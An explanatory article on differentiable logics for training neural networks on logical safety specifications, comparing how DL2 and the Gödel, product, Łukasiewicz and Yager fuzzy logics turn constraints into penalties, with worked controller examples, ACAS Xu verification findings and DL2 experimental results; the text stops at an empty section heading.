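# Differentiable logics for training neural networks on safety specifications: DL2, Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager compared

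## What does it mean to train a network on a logical specification?

A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns a logical statement about a neural network into a number that training can reduce. The statement, called a specification (or property, or constraint), is either satisfied or violated. The number is a penalty, and a lower penalty means the network is closer to satisfying the specification. Engineers use differentiable logics when they want a network to learn a known requirement during training, such as that a tiny change in an image must never change the network's answer. Well-known examples are DL2, which a group at ETH Zurich designed for neural networks, and four logics from the older field of fuzzy logic: Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager.

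A neural network computes its outputs in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, often max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. An engineer chooses a loss, a function that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. For example, if the multiple is 0.01, a weight whose derivative is 3 drops by 0.03, while a weight whose derivative is 0 doesn't change.

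### Why training data are not enough

An ordinary loss compares the network only with a finite set of examples, while a specification usually covers infinitely many inputs.

Robustness to small input changes, the standard case, requires that whenever an input x′ lies within a distance ε of a given image x, the network's outputs for the two differ by at most δ. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) tested this requirement on a classifier trained without any logical penalty on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The classifier labelled 99.17% of the test images correctly. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the requirement held for 79.41% of the images when the researchers replaced each one with a random image from its permitted neighbourhood, but for only 0.02% when they searched each neighbourhood for the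 worst image they could find. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with ε = 0.2 and the same δ, the three figures were 89.79%, 55.81% and 0.02%. Almost every test image had a violation close by, but the accuracy score and the random check gave little indication of it.

The same gap appears in aircraft collision avoidance, even though the training data there are unusually dense. ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its early prototype stored the advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, and engineers trained 45 small networks, less than 3 megabytes in total, to replace it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks with a program that searches for an input violating a property and, if none exists, proves the property. One property covered aircraft with a large vertical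 separation and a previous advisory of "weak left": the network should either report that the aircraft is clear of conflict or keep advising "weak left". The program found an input for which the network did neither, and at that input the network disagreed with the table. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A violation can therefore also mean that the specification is too strict.

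Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied what happens when the same networks steer an aircraft over time. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line. Their method usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network's advice turned it back into that path. Random testing rarely finds such encounters. Batches of 1.5 million simulations contained about 17 unsafe ones on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical gap closed over time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports similar faults in networks for vertical avoidance. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more,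 one network advised a descent at that rate. For one previous advisory alone, the analysis found 49,428 regions of counterexamples.

These collisions arise from a series of decisions combined with the motion of the aircraft. Differentiable logics mostly translate specifications about a single pass through the network, from one input to one output. As Bak and Tran stress, satisfying such properties does not prove the whole system safe.

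Training examples have another limitation that more data would not fix. Each example gives one correct answer, but a safety requirement often allows several. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ACAS Xu. When an intruder is dangerously close, the requirement excludes "clear of conflict" and accepts any of the four turns, not only "strong left". A logical formula can express this directly with an "or".

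### Why a true-or-false verdict gives no gradient

Consider a driving controller, a network that reads a camera image and returns three numbers: a pedestrian score q, a braking level b and a throttle level t. Its specification reads "if q ≥ 0.5 then b ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.1". For one particular image the network currently returns q = 0.7, b = 0.6 and t = 0.3. The specification contains three atomic comparisons, the smallest parts that can be true or false by themselves:

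| Atomic comparison | Current output | Verdict | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| q ≥ 0.5 | 0.7 | true | 0.2 above |
| b ≥ 0.8 | 0.6 | false | 0.2 too low |
| t ≤ 0.1 | 0.3 | false | 0.2 too high |

The specification joins the braking and throttle comparisons with "and", and uses "if … then" to make the pedestrian score comparison the premise and that pair the conclusion. The premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the network violates the specification.

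The obvious penalty would be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent cannot use it. Raise b from 0.6 to 0.61 and the specification is still violated, so the penalty is still 1 and its derivative with respect to b is 0. The same holds for small changes in t and q. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to any weight w is the sum of three products:

(∂penalty/∂q)(∂q/∂w) + (∂penalty/∂b)(∂b/∂w) + (∂penalty/∂t)(∂t/∂w)

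The first factor in each product is 0, so the sum is 0 for every weight in the network, and scaling up the penalty would not help. As long as t stays at 0.3 and q at 0.7, even a jump to full braking does not change the result, because the throttle comparison still fails. Where the specification holds, the penalty is constant at 0, so its slope is also 0. The penalty changes only at the boundary between the two regions, where it jumps and therefore has no derivative.

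The verdict also discards useful information. A controller with b = 0.79 and t = 0.1 gets the same score as one that accelerates at full throttle towards the pedestrian, while b = 0.79 and b = 0.80 get opposite scores. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, raise this problem for robustness, where two almost identical functions can get opposite verdicts, and conclude that satisfaction should come in degrees.

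### The training objective

A differentiable logic replaces the verdict with a graded penalty, and training then minimises a combined objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The prediction loss is the ordinary one, computed from the examples, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and takes the penalty at the worst input near each example, since a robustness property has to hold for all nearby inputs.

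The two terms can favour different outputs. Suppose the training data for the pedestrian scene come from a driver who braked at 0.6, so that the prediction loss is (b − 0.6)², and suppose the penalty for the braking comparison alone is the shortfall 0.8 − b while b is below 0.8. The total is then (b − 0.6)² + λ(0.8 − b), which is smallest at b = 0.6 + λ/2. With λ = 0.2, training settles at b = 0.7, and the controller still brakes too little. b reaches 0.8 only when λ is at least 0.4. Even minimising the total loss exactly therefore does not guarantee that the specification holds. A very large λ can reduce accuracy on other inputs, because each weight influences the outputs for many inputs and the penalty then dominates the training.

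Adding a penalty for violations to the loss pushes the network towards satisfying the specification during training, but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy it. Building the constraint into the architecture, for instance through a final layer that can only produce permitted outputs, makes violations impossible. A formal verifier tries to prove that a trained network satisfies the specification, without changing the network.

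### What a translation has to deliver

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) requires a penalty to be zero exactly when the specification holds and to be differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that points without a derivative are rare enough to ignore. These two conditions are sensible but too weak together, because the useless penalty from the previous example, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, meets both. It is zero exactly when the controller obeys the specification, and its derivative exists and is zero everywhere away from the boundary.

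Training starts in the region where the specification fails, so the penalty must also meet two conditions there. It should rank violations, giving b = 0.75 a smaller penalty than b = 0.6 when all else is equal, and its gradient should be large enough to move the weights. The shortfall 0.8 − b meets both conditions because it falls by 0.01 for every 0.01 of extra braking. Capucci and colleagues raise a related objection to the condition of zero loss. In practice the loss never reaches exactly zero, so a theorem about zero loss does not explain what a loss of 0.05 means for the network, or why lowering it should bring the network closer to its specification.

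These demands are easy to meet for a single comparison but harder to meet for connectives such as "and" and "if … then". The controller can move towards satisfying its specification by braking more, reducing the throttle or lowering the pedestrian score q. Once q drops below 0.5, the formula is satisfied because an "if … then" with a false premise counts as true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction, but the controller no longer recognises the pedestrian. A logic's formulas for "and" and "if … then" determine how the gradient is divided among b, t and q, and two logics that give the same true-or-false result in every case can divide it very differently.

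*Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) lists the decisions in designing a differentiable logic: the range of values, the connectives, the function that stands for each connective, and the treatment of atomic comparisons. DL2 uses numbers from 0 upwards, with 0 for true. Fuzzy logics use truth degrees from 0 for false to 1 for true, and the penalty is 1 minus the truth degree. Some fuzzy translations don't specify how to treat comparisons and assume that each one already has a truth degree, which a real controller does not provide.

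### Where the logics come from

Logics with more than two truth values are about a century old. Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a three-valued logic around 1920, and in 1930 he and Alfred Tarski published a version with infinitely many values. Kurt Gödel's work in the early 1930s led to another family. Fuzzy logic researchers later developed a general theory of t-norms, which are "and" operations on degrees of truth. The Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logics each use a different t-norm. All of this work was meant for reasoning with partial truth, without regard to whether the operations had useful derivatives.

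Derivatives began to matter in the 2010s, when machine-learning researchers started to put logical rules into training. Probabilistic Soft Logic, from 2012, translated rules into functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Logic Tensor Networks followed in 2016 and Semantic Loss in 2018. Fischer and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, found Semantic Loss too narrow because it handles only constraints on output probabilities. They also found Probabilistic Soft Logic poorly suited to gradient descent. In their example, two numbers start at 0.2 and must both equal 1. The gradient under Probabilistic Soft Logic is zero there, so the optimiser is stuck with the constraint unmet, much as it would be with a true-or-false verdict. DL2, which they presented in 2019, drops the scale from 0 to 1 and builds its penalty from the numerical gap in each comparison, such as the 0.2 by which the controller's braking falls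 short.

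## How does DL2 turn a specification into a penalty?

DL2 assigns a penalty to each atomic comparison in a specification, then combines these penalties by adding them for "and" and multiplying them for "or".

### The rules

Each comparison relates two terms, r and s. A term can be any real-valued expression that is differentiable almost everywhere, such as a constant, a single output, the sum of several output probabilities or the distance between two outputs. DL2 translates the comparisons and connectives but leaves the terms unchanged. In the table, L(A) is the penalty of a formula A.

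| Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|
| r ≤ s | max(r − s, 0) |
| r ≠ s | ξ if r = s, otherwise 0 |
| r = s | max(r − s, 0) + max(s − r, 0) |
| r < s | max(r − s, 0), plus ξ if r = s |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) × L(B) |

The penalty for "r is at most s" is the amount by which r exceeds s. If r is 0.2 above s, the penalty is 0.2, and if r is at or below s, the penalty is zero. "At least" is the same comparison with the sides swapped, so the penalty for b ≥ 0.8 is 0.8 − b when b is below 0.8.

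DL2 handles "not equal" differently, applying a fixed positive penalty ξ when the two numbers are equal. The distance between them is then always 0, so it can't serve as the penalty. Fischer and colleagues set ξ to 1 in all their experiments and found that the value made little difference.

DL2 rewrites the remaining two comparisons using ≤ and ≠. "r = s" becomes "r ≤ s and s ≤ r", and the two penalties add up to the absolute difference between r and s. "r < s" becomes "r ≤ s and r ≠ s". More complicated statements reduce to the same rules. For example, "the network classifies this image as a 7" means the output for 7 is greater than each of the other nine, so its penalty is the sum of the penalties for nine strict comparisons.

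The constant ξ contributes no gradient. For the strict requirement b > 0.8, the penalty is 0.01 at b = 0.79 and 0.001 at b = 0.799, jumps to ξ at exactly b = 0.8, and is 0 for every larger b. Below 0.8, the slope comes entirely from the max term, because the ξ term is flat on both sides of the jump and has no derivative at it. Gradient descent therefore gets the same directions from b > 0.8 as from b ≥ 0.8, and neither moves b away from exactly 0.8, where only the strict requirement fails. This rarely matters for a continuous output, since exact ties are unlikely. However, a specification that consists only of "r ≠ s" gives gradient descent no direction to move in. An engineer who needs a safety margin has to include it in the threshold, for instance by requiring b ≥ 0.82.

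### Negation and "if … then"

The table has no rule for "not" because the penalty of "not A" cannot be computed from the penalty of A. Every formula that holds has penalty 0, whatever the margin. For example, b ≥ 0.8 has penalty 0 whether b is 0.81 or 0.99, but its negation is nearly true at 0.81 and far from true at 0.99. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) attribute the missing operation to DL2 having a single value for "true" but a range of values for "false".

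DL2 goes back to the formula instead and moves each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, where it disappears:

- "not (r ≤ s)" becomes "s < r", and "not (r < s)" becomes "s ≤ r".
- "not (r = s)" becomes "r ≠ s", and the reverse.
- "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)".
- "not (A or B)" becomes "(not A) and (not B)".
- "not (not A)" becomes A.

The process always ends, because each step either removes a "not" or places it in front of something shorter.

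"If … then" has no rule of its own either. As Flinkow and colleagues spell out, DL2 reads "if A then B" as "(not A) or B", which gives the penalty L(not A) × L(B). The controller's specification, "if q ≥ 0.5 then b ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.1", therefore turns into "q < 0.5, or both b ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.1". With the current outputs q = 0.7, b = 0.6 and t = 0.3, the calculation runs as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Penalty |
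|---|---|---|
| Negated premise, q < 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| b ≥ 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
| t ≤ 0.1 | 0.3 − 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Conclusion | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Whole specification | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.08 |

If the controller raises b to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the penalty is 0.2 for the conclusion and 0.04 for the whole specification. Cutting the throttle to 0.1 as well reduces the specification's penalty to 0. A pedestrian score below 0.5 makes the first factor 0, so the specification's penalty is also 0 regardless of braking.

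The same rules give a penalty for the negation of the specification, "q ≥ 0.5, and either b < 0.8 or t > 0.1". All three comparisons hold at the current outputs, so this penalty is 0 + 0 × 0 = 0, as it should be for a controller that violates the original specification. DL2 searches for counterexamples by minimising the penalty for the negated specification. Its SQL-like query language uses the same translation to find inputs that meet a condition, such as an image that two networks classify differently.

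### Why the penalty is zero exactly when the specification holds

The main theorem about DL2 is that L(A) = 0 if and only if A holds. The proof starts with the comparisons and works up to larger formulas. DL2 rewrites negations, equalities and strict inequalities as logically equivalent formulas that use only "≤", "≠", "and" and "or", so it is enough to show for each of these four that the penalty is never negative and is 0 exactly when the formula holds.

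- **At most:** max(r − s, 0) is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when r ≤ s.
- **Not equal:** ξ is positive, so the penalty is 0 exactly when r and s differ.
- **And:** suppose A and B already have both properties. The sum of two non-negative numbers is 0 only if both are 0, which means that A and B both hold.
- **Or:** a product is 0 exactly when at least one factor is 0, which means that A or B holds.

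Sums and products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, so the argument applies to each larger formula, up to the whole specification. If penalties could be negative, the "and" step would fail, because a violation worth 0.3 and a surplus worth −0.3 would cancel, giving a violated specification a score of 0.

The theorem applies to one particular set of inputs and weights. It doesn't cover the phrase "for every nearby input", which Fischer and colleagues handle outside the formula by searching for counterexamples. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, added "for all" and "there exists" to the language and proved by hand that DL2 is sound, meaning that any formula it gives the value for "true" is provable in a standard system of logic. They reverse the sign so that larger values mean "truer", as in other logics, and the controller's 0.08 becomes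 −0.08. Their proof covers "and", "or" and the two quantifiers, but not negation or implication.

Affeldt and colleagues then checked soundness with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. This kind of check is useful because it exposed mistakes in earlier handwritten proofs about other differentiable logics. The check covers DL2 formulas without negation whose comparisons are "≤" or "=". It does not cover the controller's specification, because the negated premise becomes the strict comparison q < 0.5, so that specification relies on the handwritten argument.

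The theorem also does not determine how large the penalty is when a specification fails. Suppose an engineer lists the throttle limit twice by mistake. The meaning stays the same, but the conclusion's penalty rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the whole specification's from 0.08 to 0.12. Two equivalent formulas can thus put different weight on the same requirement. Fischer and colleagues use this in their query system. To keep the largest entry of a vector below a bound, they write one comparison for each entry. Comparing only the largest entry with the bound gives a gradient for that entry alone, while the longer version gives one for every entry above the bound, and their searches finish much faster.

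### The case against Probabilistic Soft Logic

For the example in which the optimiser gets stuck, with two numbers x₀ and x₁ that start at 0.2 and should both reach 1, Fischer and colleagues write the Probabilistic Soft Logic translation as

max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0)

and call it a loss. It equals 1 at the target and 0 at the start, so it is really a truth degree, and the penalty would be 1 minus this value. Their argument works for both. At the start, x₀ + x₁ − 1 is −0.6, the maximum is 0, and a small change to either number leaves it at 0. The gradient is (0, 0). The same happens wherever x₀ + x₁ is below 1, which is half of all possible starting points.

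DL2 translates the target into the penalty |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which is 1.6 at the start. Its gradient there is (−1, −1), so a descent step of size 0.1 raises both numbers from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the penalty to 1.4. Further steps raise both numbers until they reach 1.

The zero gradient is only a limited objection to Probabilistic Soft Logic, because it comes from one particular formula for "and" and is easy to avoid when the target is a plain list of requirements. *Scalable Structure Learning for Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2018) describes a model in this logic as a weighted set of clauses, each of which joins basic statements with "or" and has its own penalty. An engineer could therefore write the target as two clauses with one statement each, instead of translating it as one formula. The penalties are then 1 − x₀ and 1 − x₁, and with both weights set to 1 the gradient at the start is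 (−1, −1), the same as DL2's.

The range of specifications DL2 accepts is a stronger argument in its favour. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on Probabilistic Soft Logic already used max(…, 0) as the penalty for a linear constraint, but that work dealt with lists of linear constraints on variables between 0 and 1. DL2 accepts terms of any size, non-linear terms such as the distance between two outputs, and any combination of "and", "or" and "not".

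### Dependence on units

DL2 measures violations by absolute differences, so its penalties depend on the units. Flinkow and colleagues point out that 21 ≤ 20 gets a penalty of 1 while 21,000 ≤ 20,000 gets a penalty of 1,000, although both exceed the limit by 5%. These could be the same violation measured in kilometres and in metres.

Changing units can also change how much each part of a specification contributes to the penalty. Suppose the controller reports braking in percent, so that b is 60 and must reach 80, while q and t stay the same. The shortfall in braking is now 20, the penalty for the conclusion is 20.2, and the penalty for the whole specification is 0.2 × 20.2 = 4.04. Correcting the throttle alone lowers this only to 4, whereas correcting the braking alone lowers it to 0.04. On the original scale, either correction halved the penalty.

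Expressing all three outputs in percent restores the balance, but the penalty becomes 20 × 40 = 800. That is 10,000 times the original 0.08, because the "or" multiplies two numbers that are each 100 times larger. The weight λ in the training objective would need to change accordingly.

Fischer and colleagues met this problem when searching for counterexamples. One of their penalties added how far an image was outside its permitted neighbourhood to a term for the network's output. The two terms differed so much in magnitude that the optimiser tended to reduce only one of them. They removed the distance from the penalty and moved each candidate image back into the neighbourhood after every step. Constraints on outputs usually cannot be enforced this way. An engineer can instead divide both sides of each comparison by the typical range of the quantity, which changes the size of the penalty but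 not where it reaches 0.

### The 2019 experiments

Fischer and colleagues presented DL2 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. In their experiments, they added DL2's penalties to an ordinary loss and compared the resulting networks with networks trained without the constraint. The results therefore measure the effect of adding the penalty, but they don't show whether another logic would have done better.

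One experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The researchers labelled only 20% of the training images, left 60% unlabelled and kept the rest for validation. They sorted the classes into 20 groups, such as people (baby, boy, girl, man, woman) or trees, and required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or close to 1. This constraint allows a network to split its probability between "boy" and "man", but not between people and trees. If p is the probability of a group and ε is the tolerance, the penalty is (p − ε)(1 − ε − p) for any p between ε and 1 − ε.

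The DL2 network learned from the labels and, on the unlabelled images, from this penalty. Constraint accuracy, the share of test images for which the property held, rose from 74.80% to 90.85%. Classification accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. The baseline did not use the unlabelled images, so part of the gain may come from the additional data.

In another experiment, the penalty replaced the labels. The network received a graph with 15 vertices and had to predict the shortest distance from one vertex, the source, to each of the others. The specification set the source's distance to 0, excluded negative distances, allowed an increase of at most 1 along any edge, and used an "or" over edges to require steps of exactly 1. After training on 300 random graphs without any correct distances, the network had a mean squared error of 0.1030. A network trained on the correct distances reached 0.0895,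 and always predicting 1 gave 0.6680. The specification contained almost all the information that labels would have provided, which is unusual for a safety property.

The largest group of experiments covered robustness and related properties on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The robustness property required a high probability for the correct label on every valid image in which each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the original by at most 0.3. The Lipschitz property limited how fast the outputs could change. For any two images, each near one of two given images, the distance between the outputs had to stay below a constant times the distance between the images. Each cell gives the value without DL2, then with it.

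| Property | Dataset | Correct classifications (%) | Constraint accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 | 14 → 866 |
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 | 14 → 533 |
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 | 41 → 419 |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 | 12 → 68 |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 | 8 → 401 |
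| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 | 40 → 288 |

The baselines of 0.00% suggest that the researchers tested the networks on inputs from a counterexample search, since random neighbours would be unlikely to violate a property every time. A score near 100% then means that the search found almost no violations. It doesn't prove that none exist, and Fischer and colleagues did not run a formal verifier. For each setting, they reported the epoch among the last 25 with the highest product of the two accuracies, which biases the figures upward somewhat.

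Some properties were much harder to learn. One required the network's output for an image on the line between two training images to lie close to the corresponding mixture of the two outputs. Constraint accuracy for this property rose only from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST and from 21.24% to 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST.

The loss in classification accuracy varied by property and dataset. Fischer and colleagues suspected that it came from a known tension between robustness and accuracy, but their figures only partly support this. Training for robustness around each image did not lower accuracy, while a version that only compared pairs of training images lowered it by 4.2 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST. The Lipschitz property lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and by almost nothing on the other two datasets.

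Training time depended mainly on whether a property covered inputs outside the training set. Properties of training images alone roughly doubled the time per epoch. For properties that covered other inputs, Fischer and colleagues give a factor of about 10, but their measurements for robustness range from 10 on CIFAR-10 to 61 on MNIST. The search for violations took 50 steps per batch on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, so much of the extra time went into this search and very little into calculating the penalty.

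## How do the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logics score a specification?

The Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logics each use their own formulas to combine the truth degrees of a specification's parts into a score. The penalty is 1 minus that score. None of these logics originally had a rule for comparing two numbers.

### The rules for "and", "or" and "not"

A fuzzy logic calculates "and" with a t-norm, a function T that takes two truth degrees a and b and returns a third. It must meet four conditions:

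- The order of the parts makes no difference: T(a, b) = T(b, a).
- The grouping makes no difference: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c).
- Raising one of the truth degrees never lowers the result.
- A fully true part has no effect: T(1, a) = a.

The last two conditions imply that a false part makes the whole false, because T(a, 0) is at most T(1, 0), which is 0. Every t-norm therefore agrees with the ordinary "and" when both parts are exactly 0 or 1. The same conditions imply that the result is never above the smaller of a and b. The Gödel logic uses this smaller value, so its "and" is the most lenient possible. The drastic product, which van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) examine in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, is the strictest t-norm. It returns 0 unless at least one part is fully true, so it is almost as useless for gradient descent as a true-or-false verdict.

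"Not A" gets the truth degree 1 − a. The rule for "or" then follows from the fact that "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)":

S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b)

The function S is the dual t-conorm of T. The four logics use these pairs:

| Logic | Truth degree of "A and B" | Truth degree of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
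| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Yager, p ≥ 1 | max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) | min((a^p + b^p)^(1/p), 1) |

The number p in the Yager logic is a parameter that the engineer chooses.

In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network looking at a picture of two objects assigns 0.9 to "the first object is a chair" and 0.95 to "the second object is part of the first". The truth degree of both together is 0.9 in the Gödel logic, 0.85 in Łukasiewicz, 0.855 in product and 0.888 in Yager with p = 2. The network also assigns 0.5 to "the second object is a cushion" and 0.1 to "the second object is an armrest". For "cushion or armrest", the four logics give 0.5, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.51, in the same order.

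Some papers define these logics differently under the same names. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) follows an older algebraic tradition in which each logic has two kinds of "and", the minimum and the logic's t-norm. Its Gödel and product logics also have a different "not", which returns 1 if the truth degree a is 0 and 0 otherwise. This function is flat except for a jump at 0, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Van Krieken and colleagues define "not" as 1 − a throughout, as do Flinkow and colleagues in their comparison of the logics.

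### The same rules as penalties

The formulas look unrelated to DL2's, but they become similar once they are written in terms of penalties. Let u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b be the penalties of A and B. For the product logic, the penalty of "A and B" is then 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v), which simplifies to u + v − uv. The same substitution works for the other logics:

| Logic | Penalty of "A and B" | Penalty of "A or B" |
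|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(u, v) | min(u, v) |
| Yager | min(1, (u^p + v^p)^(1/p)) | max(0, 1 − ((1 − u)^p + (1 − v)^p)^(1/p)) |
| Product | u + v − uv | uv |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, u + v) | max(0, u + v − 1) |
| DL2 | u + v | uv |

For "and", Gödel takes the larger of the two violations u and v, while DL2 adds them. Łukasiewicz also adds them but caps the sum at 1, so it gives the same penalty as DL2 when both start from the same u and v and the sum is at most 1. The product logic subtracts uv from the sum, which keeps the result at or below 1 without a cap. DL2 could not use that formula because its penalties have no upper limit. Two violations of 3 each would give 3 + 3 − 9 = −3, a better score than full satisfaction.

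Yager's parameter moves the logic between Łukasiewicz and Gödel. At p = 1 the exponents disappear and the penalty is min(1, u + v), which is the Łukasiewicz formula. As p grows, the larger penalty dominates the sum:

max(u, v) ≤ (u^p + v^p)^(1/p) ≤ 2^(1/p) × max(u, v)

As p grows, the factor 2^(1/p) approaches 1, so the penalty approaches max(u, v), the Gödel formula. Convergence is slowest when the two violations are equal. With u = v = 0.3, the penalty is 0.6 at p = 1, 0.424 at p = 2, 0.345 at p = 5 and 0.322 at p = 10. Affeldt and colleagues also note that the Yager logic has the same algebraic structure as Łukasiewicz for every p. The structure is the same because raising every penalty to the power p turns Yager's "and" into a capped sum, which is the Łukasiewicz "and".

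The differences between the logics grow with the number of requirements a specification joins. Each t-norm can combine any number of requirements because grouping doesn't affect the result. If a specification joins ten requirements, each with a penalty of 0.1, the total penalty is 0.1 in the Gödel logic, 0.316 in Yager with p = 2, 0.651 in product, and 1 in both Łukasiewicz and DL2. With twenty such requirements, DL2's penalty doubles to 2, while the Łukasiewicz penalty stays at 1, the same as if every requirement were completely false.

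The "or" column shows a more serious problem: two of the logics can count an "or" as fully true when neither part holds. The Łukasiewicz penalty is 0 whenever u + v is at most 1, so two requirements with penalties of 0.5 each count as a fully satisfied "or". The Yager logic with p = 2 has the same problem when the violations are smaller. If both parts have a truth degree of 0.8, the sum of squares is 1.28 and the "or" counts as fully true. The Gödel, product and DL2 penalties are 0 only if at least one part holds.

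### Adding a rule for comparisons

Van Krieken and colleagues take truth degrees directly from the network, such as the 0.9 for "chair". A comparison like b ≥ 0.8 needs a rule that turns it into a truth degree.

Ślusarz and colleagues proposed the following rule for x ≤ y:

1 − max((x − y)/(x + y), 0)

If x is at most y, the truth degree of x ≤ y is 1. Otherwise, the rule divides the excess, x − y, by the sum of the two numbers and subtracts the result from 1. In their example, 5 ≤ 3 gets 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

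The rule works for positive numbers but fails for negative ones, because the denominator becomes negative. Affeldt and colleagues apply it to all real numbers, with a special case that returns 1 when x = −y, where the denominator would be 0. As printed, their formula gives the false comparison −3 ≤ −5 a truth degree of 1 and the true comparison −5 ≤ −3 a truth degree of 0.75. The special case also makes 1 ≤ −1 fully true.

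Flinkow and colleagues put absolute values in the denominator, which removes these errors:

1 − max(x − y, 0)/(|x| + |y|)

The formula is undefined only when x and y are both 0, and an implementation can return 1 in that case. Flinkow and colleagues concede that the result is no longer a pure fuzzy operator, since its inputs are arbitrary numbers.

This rule is independent of scale because multiplying x and y by the same positive number multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally. For example, 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 both get a penalty of 1/41, or about 0.024. When x > y > 0, the penalty is (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = x/y. A value at three times its limit gets 0.5, and one at nine times gets 0.8. Reporting the controller's braking in percent, which upset the balance between the requirements in DL2, does not change the penalty here.

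The ratio also means that a false comparison usually keeps a high truth degree, so its negation, which is true, gets a low one. For example, "not (5 ≤ 3)" has a truth degree of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while the equivalent "3 < 5" has 1. Ślusarz and colleagues use this example to show that a formula can be provable without being fully true in the Gödel logic. The two equivalent forms of the controller's premise also get different degrees at q = 0.7, where "not (q ≥ 0.5)" has 0 and "q < 0.5" has 1 − 0.2/1.2 = 0.833. Moving each "not" inwards to the comparisons, as DL2 does, therefore gives a different penalty from applying 1 − a.

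### The controller's score

With b = 0.6, the requirement b ≥ 0.8 becomes 0.8 ≤ 0.6, so its truth degree is 1 − 0.2/1.4 = 0.857. With t = 0.3, the requirement t ≤ 0.1 has a truth degree of 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. DL2 gave both violations the same penalty of 0.2, but the fuzzy rule gives penalties of 0.143 and 0.5, because the throttle is three times its limit while the required braking is only a third above the actual braking.

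| Logic | Calculation for "b ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.1" | Truth degree | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(0.857, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 1 − √(0.143² + 0.5²) | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| Product | 0.857 × 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.857 + 0.5 − 1 | 0.357 | 0.643 |

These are also the scores of the whole specification. The premise q ≥ 0.5 holds with truth degree 1, so every "if … then" built from these t-norms or their t-conorms returns the truth degree of the conclusion. DL2's penalty of 0.08 also included a factor for the negated premise.

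The controller's outputs are identical under all four logics, so the higher Łukasiewicz penalty doesn't mean that the controller is less safe. The weight λ can offset a difference in the overall size of the penalties. If the controller reduces the throttle to 0.1, all four logics give 0.857, because a fully true part has no effect on the result.

If the two requirements were joined by "or", the truth degree would be 0.857 in the Gödel logic, 0.929 in product and 0.992 in Yager with p = 2. Łukasiewicz would give min(1.357, 1) = 1, so training would not penalize the controller even though it brakes too little and accelerates too much.

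### Where the comparison rule has no gradient

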